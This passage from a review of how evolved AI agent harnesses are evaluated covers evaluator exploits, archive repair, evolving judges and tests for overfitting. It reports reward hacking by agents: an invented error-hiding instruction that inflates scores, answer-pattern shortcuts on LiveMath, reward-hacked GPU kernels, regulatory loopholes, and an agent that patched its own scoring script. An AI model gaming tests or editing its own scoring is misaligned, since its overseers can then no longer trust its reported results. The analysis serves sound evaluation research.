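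The same study offers a test for overfitting. A model summarises the winning strategy in a few dozen tokens, and a fresh agent tries to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data. With 32 tokens, the fresh agents came within 5% of the original result or beat it for 38 of 41 strategies. Bertran and colleagues then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 points in these runs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents given a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the result in all 38 of these cases and in 6 of the other 64.

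This test works because a short summary cannot hold many memorised answers. However, an evaluator exploit can be short enough to fit. A fresh agent that followed the three-word instruction "Return every token" would get the same false score.

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) use one set of tasks for feedback and another for selection, much as GEPA does, and keep a third set unused until the search is over.

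### Repairing an archive after an exploit

When someone finds an exploit, the search should stop selecting parents until the evaluator works. The designer repairs the scoring, then rescores the exploiting candidate and several known-good ones to confirm that the repair catches the exploit and still accepts the others. The designer should also add the exploiting candidate to the bad programs used to check later versions of the evaluator.

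Suppose the archive contains candidate 12 from the invented example, which solved 21 of 60 tasks, and its child, number 14, which has the error-catching instruction described earlier. The instruction hides six bugs and raises the score to 27. Number 17 inherits this instruction and adds a new search tool. Number 20 descends from number 7, but copied the instruction after its parent read number 14's logs. Number 21 has a better way of running tests and never received the instruction.

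| Candidate | Parent | Has the instruction | Old score | Score after repair | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | No | 18 | 18 | – |
| 12 | 7 | No | 21 | 21 | – |
| 14 | 12 | Yes | 27 | 21 | 21 |
| 17 | 14 | Yes | 31 | 24 | 26 |
| 20 | 7 | Yes | 24 | 17 | 18 |
| 21 | 12 | No | 23 | 23 | – |

Computing the fifth column takes little work if the archive kept every patch, because the repaired tests can run on the old patches without running the agents again. But rescoring alone would not stop the bad instruction from spreading. Counting only these six candidates, those with the instruction received 75% of draws under the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule before the repair, and would still receive 58% afterwards, mainly because number 17's search tool is useful. The instruction could also raise scores again if the tests had another gap of the same kind.

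Deleting number 14 and its descendants would remove number 17's tool and still miss number 20, which belongs to another branch. Searching every candidate's code for the instruction and marking those that contain it is better. Without the instruction, number 14 is identical to number 12 and number 20 is identical to number 7, so 14 and 20 can be deleted. Number 17 is worth keeping without the instruction. Measuring its new score of 26 means running the agent again, which costs \$350 at the earlier price. The mutating model should not receive the logs of any marked candidate as examples of success.

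Whether to restart depends on how much of the search came after the exploit. Here the archive still has good candidates, so the search can continue from 12, 21 and the cleaned version of 17. If nearly all recent candidates descended from the exploit, it would be better to restore the archive from before the exploit appeared. A full restart makes sense if the defect had affected scores from the beginning, since the search would then have selected even its early parents using faulty scores.

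None of the published work discussed here compares these options for evolved agents in a controlled test. The closest practical example is the repair by Poudel and colleagues, but their memory policies are much easier to correct by hand than a large agent.

### Changing the tasks as the agents improve

An evaluator may need to change even when nobody has found a defect in it. If agents solve nearly every task, their scores no longer distinguish them, and if they solve almost none, most evaluations give the search no information. Optimisation can also produce candidates unlike those the evaluator was designed for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes this argument about training models with a learned reward and recommends updating the evaluator along with the model.

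The simplest change is to draw fresh tasks of the same kind. This makes memorisation less useful, although it did not improve the final result in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. Li and colleagues instead made the tasks harder as their proof agents improved. Their search used 76 tasks at three levels of difficulty, ranging from single-step lemmas to problems from the Putnam competition for university students.

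After each generation, the system may retire tasks that every agent in that generation solved, but only if the best agent, the champion, solves more than 30% of the current tasks. A replacement comes from the next level if the champion solves at least 70% of the tasks at the retired task's level, and otherwise from the same level. Because the system counts new tasks as unsolved at first, a level cannot become harder all at once.

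A score of 32% on the new tasks may be better than 39% on the old ones. To compare them, Li and colleagues run the champion again on the new set and multiply later scores by a coefficient $c$. If the champion scored $r_t$ before the change and $r_{t+1}$ after it, then

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \times \frac{r_t}{r_{t+1}}.$$

A fall from 39% to 32% gives a coefficient of about 1.22. Over 15 generations, $c$ rose from 1 to 3.17.

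This method can make the new tasks seem harder than they are. Because of the winner's curse, the champion's old score is probably too high, while its score on the new tasks has no such bias. Suppose the champion's true rate is 35%, luck raises its old score to 38%, and the new tasks are no harder than the old ones. The coefficient then rises by about 9%. Ten such updates would more than double it and give recent agents an unfair advantage over older ones in parent selection. Rerunning several agents chosen before anyone sees their scores would reduce this error.

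Li and colleagues also tested agents on 244 held-out problems, which avoids the coefficient. The starting agent solved 12.7%, the best agent from the search with fixed tasks solved 32.0%, and the best from the search with changing tasks solved 45.1%. But they tested only two agents from the fixed-task search, compared with agents from nine generations of the changing-task search, counting the starting one. Results within the changing-task search also varied widely, and one agent from generation 9 solved just 11.9%. The result is promising, but one search of each kind is not enough to establish how much the changing tasks helped.

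Iacob and colleagues tried a similar idea on the robot-reward task from *Hyperagents*. The search began with ordinary walking, then added an obstacle that grew larger over time. In all five runs, the final agent designed a reward that made the robot jump in a held-out test, compared with three of five runs in which the task stayed the same. If the two methods were equally good, both failures would still fall in the unchanged-task group about two times in nine.

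### Evolving the judge

Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine also evolves the judging model's harness. The judge stays fixed for a set period, after which it may be replaced. During each period, the current judge grades all the agents, while the search tests possible successors on work with known answers. For a code reviewer, this work is patches that people accepted or rejected. A successor takes over only if it scores higher on this work, using a cautious estimate that treats a judge with few results as uncertain.

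When the judge changes, the system erases the scores that depended on the old judge but keeps the results of ordinary tests. It uses old agents' stored outputs to rescore them, and only when the search needs them. If the number of evaluations doubles between changes, rescoring adds at most twice the total number of evaluations, even if the system repeats every old judgement.

Candidates for the next judge can also earn credit for rejecting patches that a displaced judge accepted. This should make old exploits less effective, but it could also make the judge too strict, because some of those patches may be correct. The known answers must therefore still count enough in the selection.

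On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, the best coding agent from this search passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation. This search still used the benchmark's tests, with the evolving judge as an additional signal. The reported rates are all consistent with 112 test results per agent. If that number is right, the 7-point lead has a standard error of about 5.5 points and could be due to chance. On Polyglot the lead was smaller, 71.7% against 69.9%, but the new method used fewer tokens.

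These results show that an evolving judge can be useful for agent programs when executable tests and human labels constrain it. They provide less evidence about a judge that relies only on its own standards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that rewards a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data, and warns that a model and its evaluator can converge on a less visible form of reward hacking.

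A fixed outside measure makes this easier to detect. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) evolves written grading criteria together with the agent's harness, but tests the agents with each benchmark's own evaluator. If scores rise under the new criteria but not on the benchmarks, the criteria have probably become easier to satisfy and the agents have probably not improved.

### Patching one loophole at a time

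The most obvious way to change an evaluator is to add a rule against each exploit as it appears. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied the long-term effects of this approach. They simulated 72 sets of regulations and used reinforcement learning to train models to score highly in them. After each round, the system wrote a plain-language rule to close each loophole the model had exploited and added it to the model's instructions.

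In five of these simulations, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores mostly came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing to the end. Many of the new rules banned the wording of a strategy but left its mechanism available. In the simulations of drug patents and credit cards, later strategies worked in much the same way as earlier ones but sounded more compliant. When asked to criticise their own strategies, the models recognised on average only 37% of the loopholes they had found.

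An evolutionary search over prompts, run as a comparison with reinforcement learning, was easier to contain. Its loopholes took about as many separate rules to close, but they disappeared sooner as shared rules accumulated. Neither method evolved an agent's code, and a language model simulated the regulations and decided which strategies broke the rules. Clever wording is less likely to get past an evaluator that enforces its rules in code.

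The evaluator can avoid this cycle by checking the requirement itself, as the token count does for the memory policies. For a coding agent, a test can trigger the original bug and check that the program returns the right value. This rejects every patch that hides the error, however the agent came to write it, whereas a ban on one error-catching phrase in the prompt would be too narrow.

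## Testing whether the evolved agent is better

An evolved agent may score well during search because of luck, overfitting or more computation per task, and not because it is better. To rule out one of these causes, researchers have to retest the agent under conditions where that cause could not raise its score.

| Test | Explanation it removes | What could still produce the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks from the same benchmark | Lucky selection, memorised tasks | A shortcut that works across the whole benchmark, or more computation |
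| A different benchmark | Quirks of the first benchmark | More computation |
| A different model | A fit to one model's habits | More computation, or a benchmark shortcut |
| The starting agent with equal computation | Test-time scaling | Luck or overfitting |
| A simpler method with an equal budget | A gain that needed no evolution | Luck or overfitting |
| Several independent searches | One fortunate search | Any fault that all the searches share |

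Equal computation can refer to the computation used for each task once the agent is in use, or to the total including the search. An evolved harness that uses no more computation per task can justify a large search, but only if people use it on enough new tasks and its gain carries over to them.

### Four ways to spend five attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Every method had five attempts per task and started from the same harness, whose only tool ran shell commands.

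Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with that harness and picks one result. Sequential refinement makes the attempts in turn and gives each one a summary of the previous attempt. Harness evolution attempts every task once, has a model analyse the results and rewrite the harness, and repeats this until it has tried five harnesses. Harness scaling also rewrites the harness between attempts, but separately for each task. The table gives average success rates over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs of each.

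| Method | Without test results | With test results, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt only | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The figures without test results are less relevant to evolutionary search, which normally has an evaluator. With test results, sequential refinement did best for two of the three models, and harness scaling was slightly ahead for GPT-5.4 mini. Harness evolution trailed parallel sampling by 3 points overall, but only because of GPT-5.4 mini, where it solved 64.6% against parallel sampling's 74.1%. For the two stronger models together, these two methods were about equal.

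Wang and colleagues also report a much larger gap, with parallel sampling at 82.0% and harness evolution at 69.7%. But that comparison scores parallel sampling on the best of five attempts, selected using the tests, and harness evolution on only one.

These comparisons count the whole search against evolution but ignore any benefit from reusing the harness it produces. A harness that helped on new tasks would need one attempt at each, while parallel sampling would need five. Wang and colleagues therefore ran another search on 45 of the tasks, chose a harness by its score on 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The success rate rose by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, did not change for GPT-5.4, and fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini. The average was 63.2% before and after.

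With two attempts at each of 34 tasks, the average over three models probably has an error of 3 to 5 points. A real gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but a gain of 10 points would probably have shown up. The search was also short, and a single task moved the validation score by 10 points, which made similar harnesses hard to tell apart. The result is good evidence against this search on this benchmark, but it does not show how a longer search with more tasks would perform.

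### Dividing a gain into its sources

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of a gain on the search set came from overfitting and how much from extra computation. They compare the starting harness $H_0$ and the evolved harness $\hat{H}$ with two further versions. The first, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$, is the starting harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls, for example, the starting harness might make ten attempts and take a majority vote. The second, $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$, is the evolved harness with its shortcuts disabled. An analysis agent looks for shortcuts in the code, prompts and logs, and a person reviews the shortcuts and the matching of computation.

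If $S$ is the score on the search set, the parts of the gain are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{overfitting} &= S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}),\\
\text{test-time scaling} &= S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0),\\
\text{remainder} &= S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}}).
\end{aligned}$$

The whole gain, $S(\hat{H}) - S(H_0)$, is the sum of the gain from fitting the search tasks, the gain from a larger budget, and a remainder. In one search on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the evolved harness raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. One of its new features warned the model if a patch added 12 lines or more, a threshold fitted to the search tasks. Disabling this warning lost 3 tasks. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls, and the starting harness solved 3 more tasks when given a matching budget. The remaining 7 tasks are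 probably due partly to a more general feature that tells the model when a command has failed to change any file.

Ding and colleagues applied this method to 25 combinations of search method, benchmark and model, and found a statistically significant search-set gain in 21. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%. Both figures depend on the choice of benchmarks, as averaging the published shares separately for each benchmark shows.

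| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in a text game | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath, multiple-choice mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE, creative association | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

LiveMath has an unusually easy shortcut. In 21 of its 35 search questions, there is an option with the wording that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and the option with this wording is the right answer all 21 times. All three search methods found the pattern. Meta-Harness, which edits a harness's code, wrote a rule that selects the option by matching its text. SkillOpt put the pattern into a written skill, and AHE, which can change prompts, tools and memory, put it into the prompt.

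Testing on unseen LiveMath questions does not expose the shortcut, because 53 of the 124 test questions have the same answer. One evolved harness got all 53 right, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall accuracy of 60% would look respectable to anyone who did not separate the two groups.

In ALFWorld, an agent must complete tasks such as finding a tomato, heating it and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness used Claude Opus 4.8 to write harnesses for much smaller models. For the smallest, it produced a 503-line program of fixed rules that never called the model. This program solved every game used in the search and 93.3% of the unseen games, which included types of task missing from the search set. It would be fast and cheap for someone who only wanted to win ALFWorld games, but the result doesn't show whether the small model plans better, and the rules could easily fail in a game with different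 wording. Much of the knowledge in the rules probably came from Opus, so even people testing on unseen tasks can mistake the editing model's knowledge for an improvement in the agent.

The CREATE score rewards a large and varied set of answers, so more calls raise it on both search and test questions. In one case, the starting harness did better than the evolved one when both used the same amount of computation.

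The overfitting share is a lower bound, since the audit can miss shortcuts or find some that it cannot disable separately. The rest of the gain is an upper bound on real improvement, and it also includes luck. On SWE-bench Verified, two harnesses gained 4 and 6 tasks, with none of the gain attributed to overfitting, but did worse than the starting harness on unseen tasks. Testing significance on the same scores used to pick the winner does not correct for the winner's curse.

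Ding and colleagues also tried choosing the final Meta-Harness candidate by its score on separate validation tasks. This improved the result on unseen tasks in 10 of 16 cases and worsened it in 6. In 14 of the 16 cases, the gain on unseen tasks was still smaller than the original search-set gain.

### Gains that carried over

Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from their Darwin Gödel Machine's search on SWE-bench and tested it on Polyglot, a benchmark that had not guided that search. The agent raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%. A search on Polyglot itself reached 30.7%, which is only about four more tasks on the full benchmark. More precise file editing probably helps on both benchmarks, but facts about particular SWE-bench projects cannot explain a gain on Polyglot's exercises.

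The evolved agent also did better than the starting agent when o3-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search, so the harness probably didn't just compensate for quirks specific to one model. But some of these agents had evolved to make several attempts at a task, and gains from this kind of test-time scaling can carry over to another benchmark or model just as well as gains from a better tool.

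*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that produces a general harness and a store of past attempts with their diagnoses. Before starting each new task, the system retrieves similar successes and failures and adapts the harness, without seeing the answer or getting any feedback on that task.

On Terminal-Bench, MemoHarness had a success rate of 80.6%, compared with 72.2% for Codex, the best of four existing harnesses. It also cost less per task than the strongest commercial systems in the comparison, so higher spending does not explain its lead over them. With six other base models, the learned harness raised the average success rate by 9.8 points. On six other sets of tasks, it improved only some of the results.

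The comparison with Codex is between whole systems that differ in more than what the search added. Huang and colleagues leave tests of statistical robustness and of each component's contribution to future work. The transfer between models is therefore better evidence for the learned harness than the harness's lead over Codex is.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest positive evidence. It comes from Weco AI, a company that makes an agent for improving code against a measurable target. The company's AIDE² system rewrites a simplified version of this agent and scores each rewrite on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and the design of other agents' harnesses. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task, but the search uses a private score to decide whether to keep the rewrite. About a quarter of the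 working rewrites that the search rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

Every agent gets the same budget for each task, which covers both model use and running the code. In eight days, the search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last of which was number 85. Srikanth and colleagues then tested agents 47 and 85 on four benchmarks that had not influenced the search. The table gives mean scores with one standard error.

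| Agent | ALE-Bench, contest algorithms | MLE-Bench, machine learning | FML-Bench, research code | WeatherBench 2, forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Agent 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

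Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark. The weather task, which involved improving the numerical core of a forecasting model, was unlike anything in the search, but the result comes from only one task and three runs.

Much of the improvement seems to come from better use of the budget. The starting agent put the code and output of its earlier attempts into every new prompt and always continued from its best solution. Agent 85 instead read a short summary and divided its effort among five strategies. Its prompts were typically about one-fiftieth as long on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench, which leaves more money for further attempts when spending is capped.

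The search used Gemini 3 Flash, but agent 85 also beat the starting agent on ALE-Bench with the stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. At \$20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the evolved harness, while Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting harness. The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller, and with Fable 5 the difference was within one standard error.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether a gain on the measured task carried over to real use. They had the agents speed up GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations, and measured each kernel's speed on its own. They then used the kernels to train a language model and two kinds of image model, giving 38 combinations of kernel and training program. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster on its own but either lost over half of that speed-up during training or crashed.

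The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for agent 47 and 32% for agent 85, compared with 39% for Weco's production agent. The fall from 55% to 32% amounts to about nine cases, so it is probably real, but agent 85's lead over the production agent is only about three cases. The definition includes kernels that lose their advantage for legitimate reasons. It also counts a kernel only if it was faster when timed alone, so an agent that found fewer fast kernels would have a lower rate. Even so, measuring the same kernels in training reveals false gains that additional isolated timings would have missed.

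### Why the results differ

A shortcut raises the score less when the tasks are more varied. In LiveMath, one rule answers 60% of the search questions, while a similar trick in one of AIDE²'s three kinds of task would raise only part of the score. A single benchmark can still give good results if its tasks vary enough, which may be why the gains on SWE-bench Verified showed so little detectable overfitting.

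A weak starting harness has obvious faults to repair. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a tool that overwrote whole files, and AIDE² began with prompts that kept growing. But Wang and colleagues also began with a minimal harness and found no gain on Terminal-Bench. They suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks a current model can solve there, so the model's reasoning limits the score.

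They found the opposite on long games, even though they started from well-engineered harnesses. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar visual game by playing it, and the score reflects how efficiently it completes each level. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, letting the agent revise its harness during a game raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Letting it revise only its memory gave 59.3 and 25.9, so the skills and tools it wrote, such as one that compared successive frames, also mattered. The average improvement on five games from EdgeBench was smaller, at about 11%.

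Each of these harnesses adapted to the game it was tested on. The results show that changing a harness can help when a task is new and gives detailed feedback. They don't show that the changed harness would do better at a different game, though that may not matter to someone who wants to solve one long task.

A stronger model often has less to gain from a new harness, as with Fable 5 on MLE-Bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks, so it had more room to improve than GPT-5.4, which already solved about three quarters of Terminal-Bench. But Opus 4.8 gained a lot on ARC-AGI-3, so the gain probably depends on what share of the remaining failures the harness causes, not only on the model's strength.

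Small search sets make it more likely that an agent scores well through luck or memorisation. Ding and colleagues used 35 questions for LiveMath and 48 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and Wang and colleagues used 45. Search length also varied, from five harnesses in Wang and colleagues' experiment to around a hundred agents in AIDE². None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes.

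### Tuning numbers instead of evolving programs

Searches that evolve solution programs rather than agents need the same tests. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 such searches, each of 100 iterations, on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. The searches used OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, with five language models.

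Pelleriti and colleagues took the best programs from 30 searches on contest problems and rescored them on the contest's private tests. Both the public and the private score improved in only 9 of these searches. In many of the others the private score did not change, but in some it fell sharply. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

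They also tested a much simpler method on 36 programs from partway through the searches. They kept each program's structure and tuned only numbers such as a cooling rate or the number of restarts. Bayesian optimisation chose the next values to try from the results so far, with 24 evaluations per program. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. Of the 15 they compared with the final result of the original search, 13 matched or beat it. In one geometry problem, the full search reached 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

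Tuning began with a structure that the search had already found, so it did not replace the whole search. But the later iterations of the search often added little beyond what tuning could have supplied with less compute. An agent's harness also contains numbers, such as the limit on steps or the length of its summaries. Tuning these from an intermediate agent would be a sensible baseline for an agent search, although each evaluation would take far more compute.

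The edit histories suggest that searches also waste effort by restoring deleted code. In the median search, about 30% of added lines restored a line that the same lineage had deleted, typically about five iterations before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 searches. The exact figure is uncertain because the main text counts only identical lines, while an appendix also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers. Some repetition is also harmless, since a line with only a closing bracket could match many others.

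Pelleriti and colleagues tested how repeatable the improvements were by taking 36 prompts that had each produced a new best program during a search and rerunning each prompt ten times. The new programs almost always worked but were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. A record score can therefore depend on one lucky response, which is a good reason to repeat a search before comparing it with another method.

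### Optimising the same agent twice

An agent in regular use may go through several rounds of optimisation as new tasks appear. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested three methods over two rounds on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each method first optimised its own copy of an agent on one group of tasks. The researchers then tested the optimised agent on those tasks and a new group, before letting the method optimise on both groups. The published percentages are consistent with 12 tasks in the first round and 22 in total, with two attempts at each.

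| Agent | First group, after round one | Both groups, after round one | Both groups, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

Unlike the other methods, RELAI-VCL, which comes from the researchers' own company, rejects any change that makes the agent fail a task it could already solve. Meta-Harness's edits, such as better handling of malformed tool calls, were more general than GEPA's lessons about individual tasks.

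The scores after round one mix old tasks with new ones. If the attempts on the old tasks are the same in both columns, subtracting them leaves the results on the new tasks. By this calculation, the original agent passed 10 of 20 attempts on the new tasks, GEPA 7, Meta-Harness 14 and RELAI-VCL 13. The paper describes RELAI-VCL as the only method with positive transfer, but Meta-Harness did at least as well on these tasks.

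After round two, no unseen tasks remain, because all 22 have guided the search. GEPA's rise from 54.5% to 72.7% could therefore be more memorisation. Out of 44 attempts, RELAI-VCL succeeded on two more than before and Meta-Harness on four fewer, changes small enough that they could be luck. A rule against losing old abilities is sensible, but testing whether gains compound would need a third group of tasks that neither round used.

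Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an evolved agent is also better at running the next search. They started six 50-step searches from agent 47. Agent 47 wrote the changes in three of them, and Weco's production agent wrote them in the other three. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. Agent 47 was about as good at improving agents as the production agent, but three searches each are too few to detect a small difference.

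### A checklist for a headline gain

Srikanth and colleagues' main result is that, on four held-out benchmarks, their strongest evolved agent matches or outperforms a production agent that people developed over two years. The table tests this claim with seven questions.

| Question | Answer for AIDE² |
|---|---|
| Did the search use the tasks behind the number? | No. Three of the benchmarks cover kinds of work represented in the search, and the weather task does not. |
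| Is the baseline strong? | Only in places. Weco's own agent beat six other agents on FML-Bench, but on ALE-Bench it scored no better than the starting agent. |
| Did both agents have the same computation? | Yes, in money, on three benchmarks. On FML-Bench they had the same number of steps, which may differ in cost. |
| Could a simpler change explain the gain? | Possibly. Shorter prompts may account for much of it, and the researchers do not know which components matter. |
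| Is the lead larger than the noise? | Clearly on ALE-Bench. It is about one standard error on MLE-Bench, less on FML-Bench, and uncertain on the single weather task. |
| How many searches support it? | Three searches found improvements, but the agents tested on the four benchmarks came from one of them. |
| Could the agent affect its own score? | Yes, during the search. Agent 85 patched a scoring script that gave no credit for any test case if one of them failed. |

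The patch to the scoring script looks like a legitimate repair, but it may have raised agent 85's search score without making the agent better at research. The patch cannot explain the gains on the external benchmarks, which had their own scoring.

The results support a narrower claim than the headline. Agent 85 is better than the agent it evolved from, though the evidence is strong on three benchmarks and weaker on the weather task. Its advantage over the production agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where the production agent was a weak baseline.
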